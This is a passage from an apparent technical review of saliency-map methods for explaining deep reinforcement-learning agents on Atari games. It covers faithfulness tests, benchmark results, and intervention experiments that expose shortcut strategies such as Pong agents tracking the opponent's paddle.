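Atari games have up to 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. With 18 actions, a full contrastive explanation of one decision would need 17 maps, one for each action not chosen. Recent work has concentrated on summarising such policies instead. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) studied agents for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. They compressed each stack of frames into 16 features and calculated a Shapley value for each, so their results describe learned features rather than places on the screen.

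Their formula for a policy that outputs a single action averages the action's number over the possible inputs. This makes sense for two actions numbered −1 and 1. But with nine actions, an agent that chose action 0 half the time and action 8 otherwise would average 4, the number of an unrelated action. Renumbering the actions would change the Shapley values without changing the agent's behavior. Their formula for policies that output probabilities avoids this problem because it handles each action separately. Qian and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when they fitted simple models to imitate the agents. In Road Runner, a linear model that predicted the action's number scored essentially zero, while decision trees, which treat actions as separate categories, roughly matched the original agents.

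One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, and its Shapley values were negligible. That is the correct result for an explanation of behaviour, since nothing the agent saw changed what it did. A map of the same agent's critic could still have many bright regions, because the agent's situation would keep getting better or worse.

Large action sets also contain near-duplicates. During a rally in Pong, "up" and "up with fire" move the paddle the same way. Suppose that covering part of the screen changes their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of "up" has dropped by 0.2, so SARFA will mark the region, but the paddle still moves up 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before calculating the score removes this false signal. This requires knowing which actions are equivalent, which can change within a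 game, as it does in Breakout once fire has served the ball.

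## How can a map be checked against the network that produced it?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed. A map can look sensible without being faithful. Someone who knows Pong expects an agent to watch the ball, so a map that highlights the ball seems right. But that expectation comes from knowing the game, not from examining the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps of photographs with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. The edge detector has no access to any network, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. Atari games draw crisp objects on plain backgrounds, so people seem likely to mistake outlines for explanations there too.

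Asking people to judge a map doesn't establish whether it is faithful to the network. Huber and colleagues point out that user studies may measure only how convincing the maps look. Comparing maps with regions that people have marked has a similar weakness. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would then be faithful, but it would score lower for highlighting an area outside the box drawn around the car.

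### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Researchers can sometimes check the maps for an image classifier by adding an artificial feature that the classifier must use to label every picture correctly, then seeing whether the maps highlight it. Huber and colleagues doubt that this would work for game-playing agents, because there is no ready-made set of labelled pictures to alter and it is unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an added feature.

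In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to create correct maps by generating pictures from rules. This worked only with very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rewrote the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, which gave them a complex system whose workings are fully known. Its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference emulator on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number that changes in jumps. A gradient map would wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. When the researchers smoothed the step that places the cannon, the whole gradient fell on the cannon.

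This shows how a standard method can fail in a case where the truth is known. But that truth is about how the console draws the ball, and we cannot infer from it how an agent uses the ball. Maier and colleagues have not yet applied their system to a trained agent.

### Frames the game never produces

Without a correct map to compare against, researchers can change the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's output changes. But blurring or masking pixels produces off-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike any the agent saw in training. A large change in the output may therefore be caused by the unfamiliar image rather than the missing information. Tomsett and colleagues warn that this makes such measurements less valid, and that nobody can know in advance which kind of perturbation will avoid the problem.

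Stacked frames make the problem worse, because a mask can also create impossible motion. If a mask hides the ball only in the third frame, the ball vanishes and then returns. If it covers the same square in all four frames, the ball seems to pass behind an invisible screen.

A mask can also distort an object's apparent velocity. Suppose the falling ball from the earlier example is two pixels tall, and its centre is at height 36 in the third image and 39 in the newest. A mask that hides the ball's top row in the newest image moves the centre of the visible part to 39.5, so the ball seems to fall 3.5 pixels per decision instead of 3. After six more decisions, its predicted height is 39.5 + 6 × 3.5 = 60.5 instead of 57. If the network calculates velocity this way, the mask will change its output even though half the ball is still visible in the newest image.

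Random noise also makes a motion filter respond when nothing is moving. The rightward-motion filter described earlier outputs max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1), where x₃ and x₄ are the brightness of two pixels in successive images. If both values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the filter responds half the time, and its average output over all inputs is 1/6.

Some of these inputs resemble what agents see in training. In games with blinking objects, things vanish and return, and padding can put black images in the stack at the start of a game. But Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a higher value to an entirely black screen or one of pure noise than to the real screen, so the outputs for such screens don't reliably show what the agent does in play.

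### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking a map by destroying the network's learned weights while keeping the input the same. If the map explains what the network has learned, it should change.

1. Make a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and make a new map for the same input.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
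4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. Several measures are used to assess the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels by score, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns, and a third measure compares the directions of edges using histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs).

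For image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once, but a bird in the picture remained recognisable after the researchers randomised many layers. This method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect especially strong for pictures with a background of zeros, which many Atari screens have.

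A map that passes the test depends on the network's weights, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. The result can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially built tasks, including pictures with several objects, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

Huber and colleagues applied the test to five perturbation methods on DQN agents, using 1,000 states from each of four games. They compared each original map with both the new map and its sign-reversed version, and kept the higher similarity. Most methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests. LIME's maps kept similar edges after randomisation, but probably only because LIME divides a given screen into the same superpixels every time.

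The local blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, even though this layer produces the action scores. To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. The original method measures the importance of each location by adding up the squared changes in all the action scores. Using only the change in the chosen action's score made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

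Huber and colleagues suggest that the original score measures a general disturbance in the outputs. The arithmetic supports this. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let wₐ be the output weights for action a. The Q-value of that action then changes by wₐ · Δh, and the original score is

S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δh)².

If the weights are random, each squared term is on average proportional to |Δh|², the squared size of the disturbance, so the map mostly shows where a blur disturbs the hidden layer, whatever random weights come after it. The change for a single action, wₐ · Δh, can be positive or negative and averages zero over random weights, so a new set of weights tends to produce a different map. The same is true for logits.

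### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores that test whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts with a picture that contains no information and restores pixels in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, giving a large area.

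The insertion and deletion scores both depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval region a balloon if it is restored on a plain background, so they start insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Researchers disagree about whether the insertion or deletion score is better. Huber and colleagues use insertion because deletion is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) prefers deletion because the first few steps largely determine both scores, and those steps stay close to the real picture in deletion but to the artificial one in insertion.

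Both scores remain in use. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers methods for large vision models, describes them alongside a third, μFidelity. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) defines μFidelity as the correlation, across many sets of k pixels, between a set's total score on the map and the drop in the output when that set is hidden. This method also needs a replacement for the hidden pixels, so it can also give the network unfamiliar inputs.

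### The benchmark by Huber and colleagues

Huber and colleagues ran their insertion test on the same four DQN agents, which played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man (which the paper calls Pac-Man) badly. They tested occlusion, local blurring, SARFA, RISE and three versions of LIME that divide the screen differently, with randomly generated maps as a control.

The test takes 84 steps to uncover the whole screen. The researchers ran it in four ways on 1,000 states per game. They covered the screen with either random noise or black, and they measured either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage over the average Q-value. To make states comparable, they divided each Q-value by its value for the original screen, but they did not rescale the advantage.

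The benchmark first tested 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states and kept the best setting for each method that took no more than about three seconds per map. This limit lowered occlusion's score from 6.76 with one-pixel squares to 2.33 with two-pixel squares, and SARFA's from 7.03 to 1.46, but RISE's only from 3.21 to 2.66. The benchmark therefore compares the methods at similar speeds rather than at their best settings.

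For each test, the table gives the average area under the insertion curve for the best method and for random maps. Higher values are better.

| Game | Output | Best method, black | Random maps, black | Best method, noise | Random maps, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Q-value | Occlusion, 3.08 | 0.53 | RISE, 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | SARFA, 1.70 | 0.06 | RISE, −0.01 | −0.22 |
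| Breakout | Q-value | LIME, 7.48 | 2.13 | LIME, −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Breakout | Advantage | LIME, 0.71 | 0.07 | RISE, 0.85 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | Occlusion, 5.65 | 0.51 | RISE, 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | SARFA, 1.22 | 0.16 | Local blurring, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | LIME, 1.11 | 0.56 | RISE, −0.39 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | SARFA, 0.59 | 0.13 | LIME, 0.87 | 0.89 |

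The ranking of the methods depended on which output was being explained. With black covering in Pac-Man, occlusion was the best method for the Q-value and SARFA was among the worst, but SARFA was the best for the advantage. This fits the way each method scores a change.

The ranking also depended on what was used to cover the input. For the advantage in Pac-Man, SARFA ranked first when the covering was black but last when it was noise, with a score of −0.74, which was worse than random maps.

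In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps did best when the test used noise and measured the advantage. Their lead was only 0.02 in both games, while results for individual states had standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2. It is safer to conclude that no method clearly beat chance in these two tests.

Huber and colleagues suspected that a method did better when the test covered parts of the screen in the same way the method had when making its map. To test this, they made new occlusion maps with grey squares and SARFA maps with blurred circles. The Pac-Man results show how much the type of covering matters.

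| Maps | Output | Score with black | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| SARFA, black circles | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |

Changing black to grey turned a very good occlusion score into one below the random-map result of 0.53, and did the reverse in the noise test. Grey may suit the noise test because random brightness between 0 and 1 averages to mid-grey.

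The preprint and the version Huber and colleagues published in July 2022 report the same insertion scores but differ mainly in how they interpret them. The preprint concludes that no single method fits every situation. The published version adds that each method answers a narrower question than which region mattered most to a decision. On Pac-Man's black background, for instance, SARFA with black circles can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action. The published version also restricts to Pac-Man the preprint's observation that SARFA maps never marked the score display.

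### Does the insertion score measure faithfulness?

Insertion has the same weakness as the maps it tests, because the game would never produce almost any of the screens it uses. If the test uncovers the same positions in all four frames, uncovering the ball's newest position shows the ball in only the newest frame. The agent cannot work out the ball's velocity until the test also uncovers an earlier position.

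A map can also score well on the Q-value test by creating screens that the agent overvalues. Every curve is divided by the original Q-value, so it ends at 1. Assuming that the area under a curve is an average over the steps, as the Space Invaders scores suggest, a faithful map that simply brought the output back to normal quickly would score close to 1. But occlusion scored 5.65 in Frostbite and LIME scored 7.48 in Breakout, so the agents must have valued many partly black screens far more highly than the real ones. Small original Q-values may account for some of this, because dividing by them inflates the scores.

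This could explain why maps did so well when they were tested with the same covering used to make them. Suppose a black patch lowers the Q-value by disrupting the network's processing. A map made with black squares will mark that place as important, and a test that starts from black will confirm it, because uncovering the place removes the disruption. The map and the test then agree because they share an artefact, so their agreement is weak evidence about normal play.

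Random maps are also easy to beat as a control. They uncover scattered pixels, so whole objects take a long time to appear. Any map that concentrates on objects could do better, even if it did not depend on the network. An edge detector would be a more demanding control, but Huber and colleagues did not include one.

Tomsett and colleagues tested pixel-removal scores on a small image classifier, comparing an edge detector with four saliency methods on 10,000 pictures. They removed pixels in two orders. If a map is good, the classifier's output should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. The two orders ranked the methods in opposite ways, and the edge detector did best when the least important pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, which are also common on Atari screens,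 and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information.

The choice of replacement colour affected the ranking here too. When the most important pixels were replaced first, one method ranked highest with an average colour and another with random colours. The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its map of one particular decision is faithful. The study used only one network, so it shows that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

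ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on pictures with the supposedly important pixels removed. If the maps were right, the new network should perform much worse. The test takes a lot of computation and can evaluate only a method as a whole, not a single map. Its results would be even harder to interpret for an agent, because an agent retrained on masked screens might learn a different way to play.

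### Newer checks on policies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Atari benchmark with newer agents or tested the four stacked images separately. The most relevant new work compares maps with how agents play. Beylier and colleagues had found that bricks received much more relevance in DQN agents for Breakout than in actor-critic agents. They then had the agents play with recoloured bricks. At times during training, DQN and the closely related QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four methods.

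Recoloured bricks are unfamiliar, but they look the same in every frame of the stack, so this test creates no impossible motion. It supports the average difference between the two groups of agents but cannot confirm a map of a single decision. It shows that DQN relied on the bricks' colour, but not what information it used from them.

Another experiment used two-ball versions of Pong. In one version, only the first ball affected the reward, while in another, agents also earned a reward for hitting the second ball with the paddle. Beylier and colleagues gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had more relevance in their maps, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Because the agents had trained with both balls on the screen, these trials were closer to normal play than masking or blurring the image would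 be. However, the rewards had shaped both the maps and the choices, so a map could identify the preferred ball correctly and still be wrong about how the agent used that ball's position or motion.

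## Do saliency maps support claims about an agent's strategy?

A saliency map can accurately reflect what a network computed for one input without supporting a claim about the agent's strategy. The map may show that the network responded to certain bricks when making one decision, but the claim that the agent is digging a tunnel is about what it has learned and what it will do next. Researchers have often inferred strategies by watching maps alongside recorded play. Later experiments that changed the game suggest that maps are a reasonable source of hypotheses about a strategy but a poor way to confirm them.

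### What the early maps seemed to show

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made videos of their local-blur maps for three agents that played better than people. They recorded three episodes of 2,000 frames each and noted the strategies that stood out.

In Space Invaders, the researchers had been unsure whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked out individual targets. The actor's saliency map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same spot shortly before the reward. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to aim. In Breakout, the critic's map was almost blank at one moment, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

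Both readings are plausible, but the maps fit other readings too. The blur score squares the change in the outputs, so it cannot show whether the alien attracted the ship or repelled it. An alien directly above the ship is likely to be important and to be hit, whether or not the agent aims. Checking whether the highlighted alien was the next to be hit more often than its neighbours would have helped to separate these cases. The evidence for tunnelling comes from the critic, which doesn't choose actions during play. The critic's estimate of future reward came to depend on that part of the wall, which would happen if a ball was about to break through there, whatever the reason.

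### Did the Pong agent ignore the ball?

The Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After only watching it play, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps. While the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, "not even the ball". After the shot, they highlighted the ball but neither paddle.

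Greydanus and colleagues reasoned that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent has little need to check them in every frame. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that reliably earns a point, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

The first step of this argument is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. Blurring only the current frame leaves a recurrent agent's memory of the ball's path intact. The agent may therefore have been following the ball all along, and the paper doesn't test for this.

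Memory would also explain why the agent's own paddle was bright. The paddle's movement depends on the agent's action, and these networks did not receive their previous action as an input. If the agent sampled its actions from its policy, only the current frame could show where the paddle had ended up. The kill shot then sent the ball in a new direction, which made the remembered path useless and the current frame informative again. This explanation is an inference from how the method works, but it fits both maps without assuming that the agent memorised a sequence.

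An experimenter could test the two explanations by moving the ball to a new path in mid-flight. An agent with a memorised sequence would still send its paddle to where the original path led, while an agent that tracks the ball would adjust. The experimenter could also blur the ball in every frame since its last bounce.

Greydanus and colleagues measured the role of memory by shrinking the agent's stored memory values by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In both Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, which is consistent with the agent remembering the ball's path. However, they warn that the policy might be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance.

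Evidence from other agents better supports their broader conclusion about overfitting. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) cites earlier work in which a small change to the opponent's behaviour completely confused a standard DQN agent. That evidence comes from changing the game, and it doesn't show that this recurrent agent ignored the ball.

### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They displayed a strong "expert" agent's most probable action as a pattern of pixels at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent that could read these hint pixels did not need to look at the game. Control agents had the same training but with random hint pixels.

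After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed between the two kinds in all three games. The agents with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels, although in some frames they also responded to the ball.

The success with hint pixels is good evidence that the blur method can find a region that a network relies on, but it was close to the easiest possible case. The hints stayed in one place and contained the whole answer for the current step, and the agent couldn't replace them with anything it remembered. The ball in Pong has none of these properties, so this result does not make the dark ball any easier to interpret. The researchers also knew what the hint pixels meant because they had added them, whereas a highlighted alien or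 brick could matter to the agent for several reasons.

### How often did anyone check?

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed a set of 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further evidence, and none of those three was among the 21 based on Jacobian maps or the nine based on attention maps. The survey marks all eight claims it lists from Greydanus and colleagues as untested, including those about the kill shot, aiming and tunnelling.

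One of the three tests was simple. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it.

Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One stated that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that to be false. They propose a template for claims that an experiment could refute:

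*{Concepts X} are salient, so the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.*

In Breakout, someone might claim that the salience of the bricks shows that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Anyone who states the claim this way is predicting a behaviour that should also appear in other situations.

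Atrey and colleagues create those situations by changing the game's underlying state and having the game render the new image. They call such a change an intervention and group interventions into three classes according to what they alter.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise to the image |
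| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Reflecting the scene in a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed by accident | Moving the player to a new position |

Saliency methods mostly use distortions, such as blurs and masks, which produce frames that would never appear in the game. To test a claim about strategy, Atrey and colleagues recommend semantics-preserving interventions, such as moving a tunnel. If the agent has really learned what a tunnel is, its strategy shouldn't change when the tunnel is moved.

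They applied this idea in three case studies, using feed-forward A2C agents and ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the game state directly. They made Jacobian, blur and object saliency maps in each.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues' saliency map of a Breakout agent showed a bright region around a gap in the wall, which looked like evidence that the agent was aiming at a tunnel. They then shifted the pattern of bricks sideways. The gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, so that the whole scene was reflected. The original saliency pattern still did not return.

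This refutes the claim that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel that makes any tunnel salient. But it does not rule out a strategy that depends on position. For example, the agent may have learned to aim only at gaps on one side. A convolutional network can easily learn such a rule, because its fully connected layers have separate weights for each part of the screen. Training may also encourage it, since an agent that always digs in the same corner gains nothing from recognising a tunnel elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that relevance in their Breakout agents moved to the corners of the playing field late in training, when the agents had learned to dig tunnels there.

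The experiment also measured only the maps. The template ends with a behaviour, but the experiment did not record whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved gap. An agent could send the ball there without a bright region appearing at the gap, or fail to do so despite one. To test the strategy itself, researchers could let the agent play on from the altered state and count how often the ball enters the gap.

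### Changing the score in Amidar

The salient score in Amidar led to the hypothesis that the agent used it to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed play for up to 1,000 steps, with 50 samples for each alteration. They then tested whether changes in reward correlated with changes in the score's saliency. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

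| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one value from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 |

Jacobian maps gave correlations between 0.26 and 0.29 for the last three changes. Even at 0.29, the change in saliency accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the change in reward. The paper describes most of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but the p-values in its table are tiny for three of the four. With so many time steps, a weak relationship can easily be statistically significant, so the small size of the correlations matters more than their significance.

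Even this weak relationship may be partly artificial. When an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, so both quantities changed together.

Different changes to the score reduced rewards by different amounts, but the score stayed about as bright on the map. Its brightness therefore doesn't show how the agent uses the score, or whether that use still works. The map's suggestion that the score mattered does hold up, since altering the score changed how the agent played. The lookup hypothesis remains open. Atrey and colleagues single out as harmful the two changes that made the score jump around, but a score stuck at one value should also ruin a strict lookup table.

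### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance from the player to each of five enemies over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

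| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The paper reports no substantial correlation, but the blur maps show a weak one in the expected direction for all five enemies during normal play, so the visual impression had some basis. The correlation mostly disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves. Something else that varies with distance, such as the player's place in the maze, probably produced it.

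This is good evidence against the idea that closeness itself makes an enemy salient. It does not show that the agent fails to avoid enemies, because the test did not measure avoidance. The test also used straight-line distance, which does not account for the maze. An enemy in the next passage may be close but unable to reach the player soon. If the agent responded only to enemies that posed a real threat, its responses would correlate little with straight-line distance.

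Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses, which must then be tested with other evidence. They studied agents from two games, trained with one method, so their case studies show that an appealing interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong but don't measure how often this happens.

### When relevance matched behaviour

Saliency maps did better in the two-ball Pong experiments by Beylier and colleagues, described earlier. The researchers trained 50 agents on each version of the game. The maps divided relevance among the objects very differently for agents that earned points for hitting the second ball than for agents that did not. In their follow-up, the researchers measured this separation at 0.97, on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap completely) to 1 (they are fully separate).

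When the agents could reach only one ball, they mostly played the one with more relevance. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went to hit it in the trials, which the rewards alone would not have suggested.

Relevance on the score display was higher in agents that earned points from both balls, so the researchers repeated the choice test with all 861 combinations of displayed scores. The displayed scores affected which ball the agents chose, and the effect differed between agents. One group mostly played the first ball until the agent's own displayed score approached 40, one point short of ending the game, and then tended to switch to the second. Another group's choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10. The intervention revealed these score thresholds, which the relevance values could not have shown.

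The main result leaves some doubt about what the agents were following. The opponent in these games always places its paddle at the height of the first ball, so an agent that seems to choose the first ball could instead be lining itself up with the opponent's paddle. The choice test would not distinguish the two. Beylier and colleagues write that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature.

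Saliency maps have also led researchers to a strategy they were not looking for. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that the heat maps of a Video Pinball agent highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. They checked the recorded games and found that the agent never needed the flippers. It nudged the table to move the ball over one switch four times, which activated a score multiplier, and then nudged the ball back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real table would have tilted and ended the turn. The maps prompted the investigation, but the evidence for the strategy came from the recorded games, where the flippers were visibly idle.

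### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known shortcut in Pong, using the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, was not discovered through saliency maps. Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for PPO and DQN agents, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles. A person would expect a good player to use all three, so the maps gave no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The suspicion came from a different kind of agent, built so that people can read its reasoning. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions and calculates relations between them, such as distance. A decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. For one Pong position, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then studied the opponent's movements and found the near-perfect correlation with the ball's height.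 The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

The interventions described earlier, hiding the opponent and stopping its paddle while the ball approached the agent, confirmed that ordinary deep agents had the same weakness. Stopping the paddle is the more convincing test because it breaks only the link between paddle and ball, without changing how any object looks. Removing the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects let that agent play well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

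Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but an earlier paper had raised the possibility. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against two opponents, one that always tracked the ball and one that moved at random while the ball travelled away from it. Agents trained against the constant tracker seemed to find a much better policy. The paper suggested, based on this comparison rather than a saliency map, that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position and would generalise poorly.

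The importance maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they did not show how the agent used it. An agent might need the paddle's position to aim a shot past it, or might use that position as a substitute for the ball's, and both uses would highlight the same pixels. A reader who knows Pong will assume the agent is aiming, without noticing that this is an assumption.

### Tests on modified Atari games

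Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 17 games. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory, so the game itself draws the altered frames. They took agents trained on the original games and tested them on modified versions, most of which were meant to be no harder. About 130 people played 15 of the games and one variation of each. Their average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

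The table shows some of the agents' scores before and after a change. IMPALA is an actor-critic method, and its network here was more complex than the standard DQN design.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
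| Boxing, player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The Pong result confirms that DQN and PPO rely on the opponent's paddle, but IMPALA lost only three points, so agents don't always learn this shortcut. A score of −15 means that the other two agents still won about six points for every 21 they lost, while random play wins almost none, so they probably used the ball to some extent. "The agent relies on the opponent's paddle" is therefore a safer claim than "the agent ignores the ball".

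The Breakout results show that a finding about one agent may not hold for another. In Beylier and colleagues' experiments, recolouring the bricks sometimes removed nearly all of the DQN agents' reward, but the DQN agent in this table played as well as before when all the bricks turned red. Both results may be correct, since the two studies used different trained networks and may have used different colours, but the general claim that DQN relies on brick colour is too broad.

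Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts, because maps show where the important regions are and not how the agent reasons about them. The Pinball case suggests that "only" is too strong. A collapse in score after an alteration shows that the agent depended on something that changed, but does not always identify what. The change in Pong was narrow enough to identify it. In Boxing, however, the agent may have located its player by brightness, or the new colour may have disrupted the network in some other way. People can cope with the alterations, which shows that the game has not become harder, but the network may still fail because the new picture is unfamiliar to it.

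Such tests are becoming much easier to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as code that researchers can edit directly. Researchers can now move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, which the console's memory does not store. The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and most modifications lowered the agents' scores, including some that simplified the game or changed only its appearance.

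They also warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the objective or the best policy. In Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys brings more reward in total, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. When HackAtari removes the monkeys, these agents lose their main source of points and score almost zero. This shows that they never learned to climb to the joey, which is a real failure to pursue the intended goal. But the rewards cause this failure, and it would occur even in an agent that identified every object on the screen correctly.

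## How can one test whether an agent uses motion and not only position?

Suppose a saliency map of a Pong decision shows a bright patch on the ball, and removing the ball changes the agent's action. The agent responds to the ball, but it could be responding to the ball's height, its height relative to the paddle, its velocity, or merely its presence. The same pixels would be bright in every case. An experimenter needs a situation in which these possibilities lead to different actions to tell them apart.

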